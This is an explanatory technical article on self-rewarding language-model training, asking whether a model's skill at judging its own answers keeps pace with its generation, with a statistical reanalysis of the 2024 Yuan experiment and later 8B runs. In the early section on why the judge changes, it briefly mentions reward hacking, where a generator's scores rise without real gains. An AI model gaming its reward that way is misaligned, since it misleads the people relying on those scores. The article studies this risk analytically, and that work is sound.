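# Whether a language model's judging skill keeps pace with its generation in self-rewarding training

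## How a self-rewarding loop works and how judging is measured

Self-rewarding training improves a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) using scores that the model gives to its own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them, a training step shifts it towards the answers that scored well, and the new model repeats the process. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, hoping to overcome a limit of earlier methods, which depend on a stock of human preferences. The loop can keep helping only while the scores separate better answers from worse ones. But training keeps changing the model that gives the scores, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that its skill at judging grows along with its skill at answering. Whether it does has to be tested, which is difficult because "judging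 well" can mean several things, and a model can do well in one sense and badly in another.

### One iteration, step by step

The *generator* is the model when it writes answers (papers also write "actor", "policy" or "solver"), and the *judge* is the model when it scores or compares them. An *iteration* is one round of generating, judging and training, and it turns model $M_t$ into model $M_{t+1}$:

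1. Somebody collects prompts, or a model writes them. Yuan and colleagues had a separate, unchanging model write new prompts in the style of human examples.
2. $M_t$ writes several answers to each prompt. The sampling is random, so the answers differ. Yuan and colleagues drew four per prompt.
3. $M_t$ reads each answer back inside a judging prompt and writes out a score.
4. The highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring answer become a *preference pair*: two answers to one prompt, one labelled better. If their scores tie, the pair drops out.
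5. Training on the pairs, by direct preference optimization (DPO, on which more below), produces $M_{t+1}$.

Yuan and colleagues trained $M_1$ on human-written answers and examples of scored answers, so $M_2$ is the first model trained using self-assigned scores. The numbering differs in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up also from Meta, where $M_1$ has already been trained on self-made pairs.

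In step 3, the model grades answers by following a prompt, as it would any other instruction, a technique called LLM-as-a-judge. The prompt that Yuan and colleagues wrote awards up to five points, one each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, clear and well-organized writing, and expert quality. The judge writes a short justification and then the total. Because this text is also sampled at random, the same answer may earn a 3 on one reading and a 4 on the next, so Yuan and colleagues averaged three readings, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* averaged eleven. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) provides some evidence that repetition helps. Its model also gives itself feedback on open-ended questions, and voting over six judgments raised the model's score on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with known winners, from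 87.0 to 89.6.

The wording of the prompt can greatly affect how accurately a model judges. With the same weights, the model ordered 65.1% of pairs as human raters had when given Yuan and colleagues' additive prompt, but only 26.6% when given a prompt that offered the five grades as a multiple choice. The lower figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because tied scores count as misses. A judge is therefore a set of weights plus a prompt, and a model's accuracy with one prompt is a poor guide to its accuracy with another.

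Later loops vary the form of the judgment. In *SIGMA* (2026), the model grades each criterion yes or no in a separate call, and the reward is the mean of the verdicts. In *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, a judge with a copy of the generator's weights compares each line of reasoning with a reference. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses no judging prompt and scores an answer by the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own judge in training and Kimi K2 learns from a rubric-based critique of itself, but neither developer reports whether a score of 0.8, for example, means that the answer is right 80% of the time.

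### What DPO does with a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised the training step as a shortcut. The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to human preferences and then trains the language model to earn high reward without drifting far from where it began. DPO skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model straight from the pairs, by minimizing

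$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a reference model with fixed weights. $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ measure how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the loss shrinks as $\Delta_w$ rises relative to $\Delta_l$. The constant $\beta$ comes from the drift penalty in the older recipe, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

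Rafailov and colleagues also show that each update raises the probability of the winner, lowers that of the loser, and puts more weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero and the weight is one half. Suppose training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Yuan and colleagues used, the weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, so training keeps pushing on that pair almost as strongly as before.

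The DPO loss doesn't check whether the judge ordered the two answers correctly. If the judge has them the wrong way round, DPO raises the probability of the worse answer just as strongly as it would have raised that of the better one. The loss also ignores the size of the difference in scores. It treats a pair scored 5 and 1 the same as a pair scored 4.3 and 4.0, although the judge is much more likely to have misordered the close pair. The drift penalty offers only limited protection, because *Why Self-Rewarding Works* uses the current model as the reference in each round, which restrains the model within a round but doesn't limit how far it drifts over many rounds.

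### Why the judge changes even if nobody trains it

The generator and the judge are the same weights under two different prompts. Any DPO step that makes some answer more likely changes those weights, so it also changes the output under the judging prompt, even when the training data contain no judging. After $M_1$, Yuan and colleagues added no more examples of scored answers, and the preference pairs the model generated seldom look like judging tasks, yet $M_2$ and $M_3$ judge differently from $M_1$.

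Training might improve the judge because scoring from a prompt is itself a case of following instructions, so general practice with instructions could carry over. Yuan and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for the improvement they saw. But no term in the loss rewards a correct judgment. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* is motivated by the concern that if the judge does not improve, training the generator against it may quickly level off or may end in *reward hacking*, where the generator's scores rise without an improvement in the quality they should measure.

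In standard RLHF, by contrast, the reward model is a separate network, held in memory beside the generator, the reference model and a fourth network that helps to estimate returns (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Its weights are frozen while the generator learns, so a given answer gets the same score throughout training, and the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test cannot change. It can still fail in use, because the generator's answers change. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the drift penalty, which keeps the generator's answers close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately.

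In an intermediate arrangement, the judge and generator start with the same weights, but only the generator's weights change during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses this arrangement in a baseline adapted from Yuan and colleagues' method, in which the judge is a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B, the generator's starting model. Researchers call both this arrangement and the fully shared loop self-judging, but a result about one may not hold for the other.

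### Measures of judging

The commonest measure is *pairwise accuracy*. Take a set $P$ of pairs in which somebody has established that $y^+$ is better than $y^-$, and let $s$ be the judge's score. Then

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\,s(x, y^+) > s(x, y^-)\,\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Ties are a nuisance, and on a five-point scale there are many. Imagine a judge that orders 50 pairs out of 100 correctly, orders 10 wrongly and ties on 40. Its accuracy is 50% if ties count as misses, 70% if each counts as half, and 83% if one drops them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives both the half-credit figure and the figure without ties, and the two can tell rather different stories. It also matters who decided which answer is better. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings, whereas much later work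 uses a stronger model such as GPT-4, in which case "accuracy" means agreement with that model.

When a prompt has more than two ranked answers, *rank correlation* compares the judge's whole ordering with the correct one. For $n$ answers without ties, the usual versions are

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} \quad \text{(Spearman)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2} \quad \text{(Kendall)},$$

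where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of answer $i$, and $C$ and $D$ count the pairs that the judge orders correctly and wrongly. Both run from $-1$ (reversed order) to 1 (perfect order). They are coarse on short lists. Yuan and colleagues' test prompts had 2.85 ranked answers on average, and with three answers Kendall's $\tau$ for one prompt can only be $-1$, $-\tfrac13$, $\tfrac13$ or $1$. Without ties it also equals $2\,\text{Acc} - 1$ over the same pairs, so it is pairwise accuracy on a different scale.

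Where answers are simply right or wrong, as in arithmetic, the judge can accept or reject each one alone. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses a set of measures that fits this case:

$$\text{TPR} = \Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}], \qquad \text{FPR} = \Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}], \qquad \text{discrimination} = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

TPR is the *true-positive rate* and FPR the *false-positive rate*. A perfect judge has a discrimination of 1, and a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a discrimination of 0, however many it accepts. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct and $p$ the share that the judge accepts. The *judge–truth gap* is

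$$p - a = (1 - a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,(1 - \text{TPR}),$$

or in words, wrong answers that the judge lets through minus right answers that it turns away, each as a share of all answers. A large positive gap is a clear sign of trouble. A gap of zero, though, is no certificate of health, because the two errors can cancel. If half the answers are correct and the judge accepts at random half the time, the gap is exactly zero and so is the discrimination.

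### Fixed pairs and current answers

Each of these measures depends on whose answers the judge is reading. *Fixed-set accuracy* is measured on a test set that stays the same across iterations. *On-policy accuracy* is measured on answers the current generator has just written ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the generator). With a fixed set, only the judge changes, so any change in accuracy comes from the judge. But in the loop, the judge scores the generator's latest answers, which change every round, and never the test pairs.

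An invented example shows how much a fixed test set can differ from a model's own answer pairs. Suppose that in some pairs the worse answer contains a gross error, such as ignoring half the question, and in others only a subtle one. The fixed test set has 60 gross pairs and 40 subtle pairs, and pairs of $M_1$'s answers have the same mix. $M_2$ has mostly stopped making gross errors, so its own pairs are 10% gross and 90% subtle.

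| Judge | Accuracy on gross errors | Accuracy on subtle errors | Fixed-set accuracy | On-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 90% | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| $M_2$ | 95% | 65% | 83% | 68% |

The judge has improved on both kinds of error. Its accuracy rises by five points on the fixed set but falls by ten on-policy, only because the generator's mistakes are now harder to see. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) described the same opposing effects across models of different sizes, before self-rewarding loops existed. Larger models discriminate better in absolute terms, but the flaws in their own answers may be subtler.

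Measuring on-policy accuracy requires new labels at every iteration. These take almost no effort to produce for arithmetic with known results, but for open-ended chat, people or a stronger model must compare the new answers. This is probably why Yuan and colleagues tested their judges on human-written answers and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested its judges mostly on answers from the model at the start of training. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also includes a test in which the judge ranks seven of the starting model's answers and GPT-4 compares the judge's top and bottom choices. The pairs vary with the judge, but none of the answers come from later generators.

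*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) moves closer to actual use by measuring reward models on examples from the set that trains the generator, although its "true" labels come from yet another reward model. Agnihotri and Kapoor go all the way and log a judge on the generator's answers throughout training. They fitted its scores to labelled answers from other models and then froze it. On problems that the generator had mostly failed before training, the judge gave a mean probability of 0.28 that an answer was correct, when 0.17 of the answers were. (The judge is their own company's product, so this is at least an admission against interest.)

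### Three meanings of "keeping pace"

In its simplest form, the claim that a judge keeps pace with its generator means that the judge's accuracy on fixed pairs rises over the iterations. This version is the easiest to test, but the table above shows that rising accuracy may tell us little about the loop.

A more demanding claim is that the judge stays as accurate on the generator's current answers as it was on earlier ones. If the answers get harder to judge and the judge is still right as often as before, it has kept up. *J-Zero* (2026) makes this aim explicit. It updates its judge to suit the latest generator and reports accuracy on a static benchmark separately.

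The third claim is that the judge's scores still carry enough signal to improve the generator during training. Even an accurate judge can fail to provide that signal. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains generators with a method that rewards each answer for beating the average of its group, so the generator learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score. A judge with 8 billion parameters had strong accuracy on a fixed set but gave almost constant scores within each group. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters varied its scores more and produced the best generator in the comparison. The check of the scores covered only eight groups of four answers, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't establish a general rule. The loop with preference pairs has the same weakness because tied pairs are dropped. *Meta-Rewarding Language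 Models* reports that scores moved gradually towards the maximum during training, which made further improvement hard to detect.

Gains in generation and judging can't be compared directly because they are measured in different units. Researchers usually score a generator by its win rate, the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers its answer to a rival's, and a judge by pairwise accuracy. Win rate depends on the rival, while pairwise accuracy depends on how hard the pairs are and starts from about 50% for guessing. A ten-point rise in win rate and a two-point rise in accuracy therefore don't necessarily mean that judging has fallen behind. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* avoids this problem. It tests whether a model can improve its output by using its own discriminator, which expresses judging skill as a gain in answer quality. The generation–verification gap,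 a later and more formal measure, is based on the same idea.

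## The 2024 experiment in which judging improved untrained

The claim that a judge can improve without any training in judging comes from the paper that introduced the self-rewarding loop, which Yuan and colleagues released in January 2024 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. They tested three successive models as both generators and judges, and reported a large gain in generation and a gain of three percentage points in judging. The test set for judging had only a few hundred answers, so the three-point gain may be too small to support the claim.

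### The seed data and the two rounds

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, an openly available Meta model with 70 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Their seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts, each with several answers written and ranked by people. They took 3,200 top-ranked English answers as examples of following instructions.

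They also needed examples of judging, but Open Assistant has rankings without scores or justifications. So they trained a model on the 3,200 instruction examples alone (the "baseline" below), had it score ranked answers under the additive five-point prompt, and kept the judgments whose scores agreed with the human order. This left 1,630 judging examples for training and 541 for testing (1,775 and 531 in the first version of the paper). The judging data are therefore the model's own writing, filtered by human rankings, and the test and training answers come from the same collection.

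$M_1$ is Llama 2 70B after supervised training on both seed sets. In the two self-rewarding rounds that followed, Llama 2-Chat 70B generated the new prompts. Training $M_1$ on the first round's 3,964 preference pairs produced $M_2$, and training $M_2$ on the second round's 6,942 pairs produced $M_3$.

Yuan and colleagues used an outside model to help decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, they saved a copy of the model and had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare its answers with those of the previous copy on 253 validation prompts. Claude 2's preferences therefore helped select $M_2$ and $M_3$ as generators, but the researchers did not select either model for its judging.

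### The two curves

The main test of generation is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each of 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's and picks the better one. The test of judging compares the model's scores with the human rankings in the Open Assistant test set.

| | Baseline | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generation** | | | | |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
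| **Judging** | | | | |
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers scored 5 that humans ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Prompts with the whole order right | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

The win rate doubled in two rounds. Each new model also did better than the previous one in direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, again with GPT-4 as evaluator. $M_2$ beat $M_1$ on 55.5% of them and lost on 11.7%, and $M_3$ beat $M_2$ on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The rest were ties.

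All five judging measures improved from $M_1$ to $M_2$. From $M_2$ to $M_3$, three rose, the share of prompts with the whole order right did not change, and the share of top-scored answers that humans also ranked first fell from 44.3% to 43.2%. That last share is low for every model. With 2.85 answers per prompt, an answer picked at random is the humans' favourite about 35% of the time, so a perfect 5 from any of these judges is only weak evidence that humans would rank the answer first. This may be why another variant of the method failed. Yuan and colleagues added 11,254 answers with a perfect score to the supervised training data, without any losing answers, and did no better than the baseline (29% wins against 30%).

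### Which training produced the gain

Most of the gain in pairwise accuracy came from the labelled judging data, which raised it by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two self-rewarding rounds then added 3.0 points. The rank correlations, however, rose more during the self-rewarding rounds. Kendall's $\tau$ rose by 0.020 with the labelled data and then by 0.071 over the two rounds, and Spearman's $\rho$ followed a similar pattern.

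Ties probably explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues don't state how they counted tied scores, but their figures leave a clue. If ties earned half credit, $\tau$ would equal $2\,\text{Acc} - 1$, or 0.57 for $M_1$, and if ties counted as misses it would be at least that high. The reported value is 0.25. The figures fit together much better if pairwise accuracy leaves tied pairs out, in which case

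$$\tau \approx (2\,\text{Acc} - 1) \times (\text{share of pairs without a tie}).$$

Solving for the share gives about 44% for $M_1$, 52% for $M_2$ and 51% for $M_3$. These are rough, since there are several versions of $\tau$ and an average over prompts differs from one over pairs. The same sum gives 77% for the baseline, which is hard to square with that model's habit, when it ran the loop itself, of scoring nearly everything 4. (If ties were left out, they also can't explain the 26.6% accuracy of the multiple-choice prompt. Its rank correlations were negative too, so it mostly put answers in the wrong order.)

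If this reconstruction is about right, part of the 13.6-point jump may have come from $M_1$ giving equal scores to pairs that the baseline had scored differently and often ranked wrongly. The later 3.0-point gain would then be more impressive than it looks, because $M_3$ gave equal scores to fewer pairs than $M_1$ and still ranked a larger share of the rest correctly.

### How much of it could be chance

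The accuracies come without error bars, but the size of the test set allows an approximate calculation. Treating each of the 541 test examples as one scored answer, there are $541 / 2.85 \approx 190$ prompts. A prompt with $k$ answers gives $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so the set holds roughly

$$190 \times \frac{2.85 \times 1.85}{2} \approx 500 \text{ pairs}.$$

The standard error is the typical amount by which a result would vary if somebody drew a different set of test questions. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out along with the formulas for comparing two models. Here that gives

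$$\text{SE}(M_1) \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.787 \times 0.213}{500}} \approx 1.8, \qquad \text{SE}(M_3) \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.817 \times 0.183}{500}} \approx 1.7$$

percentage points, and for the difference $\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.7^2} \approx 2.5$. The gain of 3.0 points is only 1.2 standard errors.

This simple version overstates the uncertainty if the two models, which judged the same pairs, tend to find the same ones hard, because much of the noise then cancels. How much cancels depends on the correlation between their errors, which nobody has published. The simple version also understates the uncertainty in two ways. Pairs from one prompt share answers, so they aren't independent. Miller found that this kind of grouping made the true standard error about three times the naive one on a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage. Dropping ties would also shrink the sample, to perhaps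 250 pairs.

| Assumptions | Standard error of the gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 500 independent pairs, unrelated errors | 2.5 points | −1.9 to 7.9 |
| 500 independent pairs, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.8 points | −0.5 to 6.5 |
| 190 independent prompts, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.9 points | −2.7 to 8.7 |
| 250 untied pairs, unrelated errors | 3.6 points | −4.0 to 10.0 |

All four intervals include zero, but a three-point gain could still be statistically significant. On 500 pairs, it means that $M_3$ judged 15 more pairs correctly than $M_1$. If the two models disagreed on fewer than about 58 pairs, and the pairs were independent, that gain would pass the usual 5% test. Checking this would require the item-by-item judgments.

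The other four measures don't add much, because they all come from the same scores on the same answers. The share of prompts whose answers were all ranked in the right order rose from 13.1% to 14.3%, which is about two prompts out of 190. The 10.5-point rise in win rate over 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points by the same method, so prompt sampling can't explain it. The experiment is good evidence that the generator improved, as judged by GPT-4. The judging results are compatible with a gain of several points or no gain. They are some evidence against a collapse in judging, since a large fall in fixed-set accuracy would have been visible even on a test this small.

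### Does instruction following carry over to judging?

According to the carry-over hypothesis, $M_2$ and $M_3$ became better at judging because they became better at following instructions in general. But two results from the experiment by Yuan and colleagues don't fit well with a tight link between judging and following instructions.

Training on the judging examples raised $M_1$'s pairwise accuracy 13.6 points above the baseline's but left its answers about as good (30.5% wins against 30.9%). The hypothesis concerns transfer in the opposite direction, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does mean that the same weights can improve a lot at judging without improving at generation.

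In a side experiment, the baseline went through the loop without being trained on the judging examples. It often failed to write its score in the required format, and when it succeeded, the scores typically converged on 4, so few pairs were usable. The first round produced 541 usable pairs (the test set happens to be the same size) and the second only 429. Yet the generator improved in both rounds, though much less than in the main run. If better instruction following had carried over to scoring, the second round should have produced more usable pairs, unless it started from fewer prompts. But the number of usable pairs depends on how widely the scores spread as well as on whether they are right, and Yuan and colleagues don't report accuracies for these models.

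Comparisons across finished models seem to support the hypothesis more. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers and again by how well their judgments agreed with GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 on AlpacaEval prompts and 0.97 on the more technical Arena-Hard prompts. Before computing these figures, they removed more than half of the answer pairs because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Without that step, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79.

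But these models differ in size, developer and training data, any of which could raise both skills together. The correlation across models therefore doesn't show that improving one skill in a given model would improve the other. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the relation holds while a single model trains.

The link between answering and judging is much weaker on single questions. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether 11 models were better at judging another model's answer to a question when they could answer that question themselves. They controlled for whether the judged answer was correct, because most of the judges tended to accept any answer. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset, and below 0.5 in all of them. Across whole datasets, however, better answerers tended to be better judges.

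The two studies are compatible, since one compares models and the other compares questions within a model. Together they make it unlikely that judging improves simply because the model comes to know more answers. That was already an unlikely explanation for the 2024 experiment, because $M_3$ scored almost the same as $M_1$ on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (69.37% against 69.34%), and lower on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (53.1% against 57.5%). If something carried over to judging, it was more likely a general skill in handling prompts, such as attending to all the criteria in the list, but neither study measures that during training.

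### Rival explanations and how to separate them

Better adherence to the score format could well explain the gain over the baseline, whose unreadable scores were a problem in the side experiment. It is a less convincing explanation for the last three points, because $M_1$ had already trained on 1,630 examples in that format. A table of unreadable scores per model would have settled this, but Yuan and colleagues don't provide one.

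A change in the spread of scores is harder to rule out. A judge may be able to tell which of two answers is better and still give both the same score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100, so 67% of pairs tied. On 3,662 tied pairs where one answer was better according to the reference labels, GPT-5 chose correctly 78.5% of the time when asked directly which was better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) recovers some of the hidden information by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Both methods raise measured accuracy without changing the model's weights. A DPO step that spread the scores out could have a similar effect without improving the model's ability to tell which answer is better.

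There is a little evidence on whether self-rewarding training spreads out the judge's scores. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reimplements the method on Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, because no code or data from the earlier work were available. From 5,000 prompts per round, the three rounds gave 3,696, 3,588 and 3,646 pairs with unequal scores, so the share lost to ties stayed between 26% and 28%. This is mild evidence that self-rewarding training does not steadily reduce ties, although the back-calculation from Kendall's $\tau$ suggests that it did so once, between $M_1$ and $M_2$, in the 70B run.

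The judge may also have started to score long answers higher as the generator started to write them. If the Open Assistant raters tended to prefer fuller answers, that alone would raise the judge's accuracy. RM-Bench guards against this by separating pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. *J-Zero* later reported a rise on RM-Bench from 92.61% to 93.95% for a judge updated during the loop.

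The most useful control would be a forced choice. $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ would each be asked which answer is better in the same pairs, with each pair presented in both orders, and their judgments would be taken from the probabilities of "A" and "B" instead of a sampled written score. This would remove format errors and tied scores, so any remaining gain would need another explanation. If a forced choice isn't practical, the results should at least report ties explicitly. *Ties Matter* (2023) proposes an accuracy measure for machine translation metrics that credits a metric for predicting a tie where the human raters also tied, and penalizes it for predicting other ties.

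Ruling out chance takes more data. If two judges disagree on a fifth of the pairs, detecting a three-point difference between them with 80% power takes about 1,700 independent pairs, more than three times as many as the 2024 test had. Repeated judgments also help. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging several outputs per question and comparing models question by question can reveal differences several times smaller than the usual method can.

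Even a forced choice on a large test set would only establish that judging improved. To test the carry-over hypothesis, one could train $M_1$ on good answers from an outside source, without any examples of judging, until its win rate matched $M_3$'s. If instruction following carries over to judging, this model should judge about as well as $M_3$. Training a second copy of $M_1$ on the original preference pairs, with winners assigned at random, would show how much DPO changes judging when the pairs carry no information about quality. Yuan and colleagues ran neither control, which is understandable given the cost of training a model with 70 billion parameters.

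### Limits that Yuan and colleagues state

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" describes its results as preliminary. The researchers ran three iterations in a single setting and did not know how the effect would change with more iterations or with stronger or weaker base models. Meta repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model later in 2024.

Yuan and colleagues also note that answers grew longer, from an average of 1,092 characters for $M_1$ to 1,552 for $M_2$ and 2,552 for $M_3$. Evaluators tend to rate longer answers higher, so some of the rise in win rate may reflect length. In a small check, they compared answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4's overall verdict, but they left a fuller human evaluation and any study of reward hacking to later work. AlpacaEval is also an imperfect guide to human preferences. Across 23 models, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between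 its raw win rates and human votes on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard.

The improvement was uneven across subjects. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a model grades out of 10, the score for role-play rose from 7.65 to 8.73 between $M_1$ and $M_3$, while the score for mathematics rose from 3.05 to 3.50. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with known answers, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The scoring prompt may partly explain this, since its criteria include relevance, coverage and organization, and none of its five points depends on checking a calculation.

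Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to saturate in realistic settings. Judging improved by 1.7 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second, but the 0.4-point difference is far too small to detect with this test set, so it isn't evidence that saturation had begun.

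## Later runs in which judging stood still

The closest repeat of the 2024 experiment is a baseline in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. A model with 8 billion parameters went through four self-rewarding iterations, during which it got no training in judging. The generator kept improving, but the judge did not improve on a fixed set of answer pairs. Other groups ran similar loops on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and several saw the generator stall or get worse after an iteration or two. They mostly blamed the judge, but few tested it at each iteration, and a generator can stall for other reasons.

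### The 8B repeat

The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, could already follow instructions, so the researchers trained it only on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples before the loop. In each iteration, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Length limits kept the answers at about 2,000 characters throughout.

The table's first row gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for the evaluator's preference for long answers. The other rows give the judge's agreement with GPT-4 or with human rankings. Ties count as half right unless the row excludes them.

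| | Before the loop | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's win rate | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| GPT-4, fixed pairs | 51.48% | 56.54% | 52.67% | 55.65% | 52.97% |
| GPT-4, pairs the judge picked | 61.66% | 55.17% | 54.89% | 61.13% | 64.44% |
| The same, without ties | 73.51% | 59.59% | 60.00% | 72.68% | 78.42% |
| Human rankings | 63.20% | 63.04% | 64.14% | 60.23% | 61.48% |
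| The same, without ties | 64.59% | 65.04% | 67.17% | 61.63% | 62.22% |

The researchers made the fixed pairs by having the starting model write two answers to each test prompt and having GPT-4 compare them in both orders. They kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4's two verdicts matched. With so few pairs, each figure has a standard error of nearly 4 points, and the difference between the judge's best and worst iterations is about seven pairs. The change from the first iteration to the fourth is −3.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −14 to 7 if the two models' errors are unrelated. The fixed pairs therefore show no sign of improvement, but they can't rule it out, since a gain of three points, like the one in the 70B experiment, is well within that interval.

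The four figures are better evidence about the level of judging skill. None is as much as two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. Surprisingly, the generator gained ten points of win rate from a judge that could barely tell two of the starting model's answers apart.

The pairs help to explain this, because they are the judge's top and bottom choices out of seven answers, as in the loop itself. Training therefore depends on whether the judge can separate the extremes, which is easier than ordering two answers drawn at random. But each judge picks its own pairs, so a later judge may score higher because it judges better or because it happens to pick pairs that are easier for GPT-4 to confirm.

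Ties also make the two measures differ. If $A$ is the agreement with ties counted as half right and $A'$ is the agreement without them, the share of ties is $(A' - A)/(A' - 50\%)$. Ties make up 46% to 51% of the self-picked pairs in every iteration, but only 4% to 22% of the fixed pairs. The answers a judge scores highest and lowest should tie less often than two random ones, so most of the ties in the self-picked pairs probably come from GPT-4, in cases where its verdict changed with the order of the answers. The fixed set excludes such cases. Without ties, agreement on the self-picked pairs rises from 60% to 78% across iterations, too large a rise to attribute to chance.

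The comparison should start before the loop, when the judge's figure was already 73.5%. It fell about 14 points in the first iteration and rose about 19 over the later ones, so most of the later rise was recovery. The published percentages fit a test of roughly 370 prompts, about half of them tied. If so, the net gain of five points is only about one standard error.

The human rankings come from the same collection that Yuan and colleagues used, and the two experiments' results on them conflict less than they seem to. After two rounds, the 8B judge had gained 2.6 points with ties excluded, close to the 70B model's 3.0. It then lost 5.5 points in a third round, which the 70B model did not have. That loss is a little under two standard errors, so it may be noise. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests that judging human answers became harder as the model's own answers grew less similar to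 them.

### Loops in which the generator stalled

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a prompted self-judge as a baseline for its method. Both starting models had already been trained with DPO on an outside preference set. With the self-judge, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-DPO rose from 18.20% to 20.30% and then 21.80% over two iterations, but fell below its starting point to 16.86% in the third. Zephyr-7B peaked at 15.36% after one iteration, then fell to 14.14% and 13.95%.

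Chen and colleagues did not track the judge over the iterations, but two of their other results count against blaming these falls on judging. Their own method replaces the prompted score with the *implicit reward*, which measures how far training has raised the probability of an answer relative to a reference model ($\beta\Delta$ in the notation of the DPO loss). It did much better for two iterations, reaching 27.55% on Llama-3, but also fell in the third, to 20.61%. If judging were the cause, two different kinds of judge would have had to fail in the same iteration. In another baseline, they trained Zephyr repeatedly on the outside preference set, with no self-judging, and its win rate dropped from 13.40% after the first round to 4.96% after the second. Repeated DPO can evidently harm a generator even when the model does no judging. Chen and colleagues suspect that the third-iteration falls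 come from using the same prompts in every iteration.

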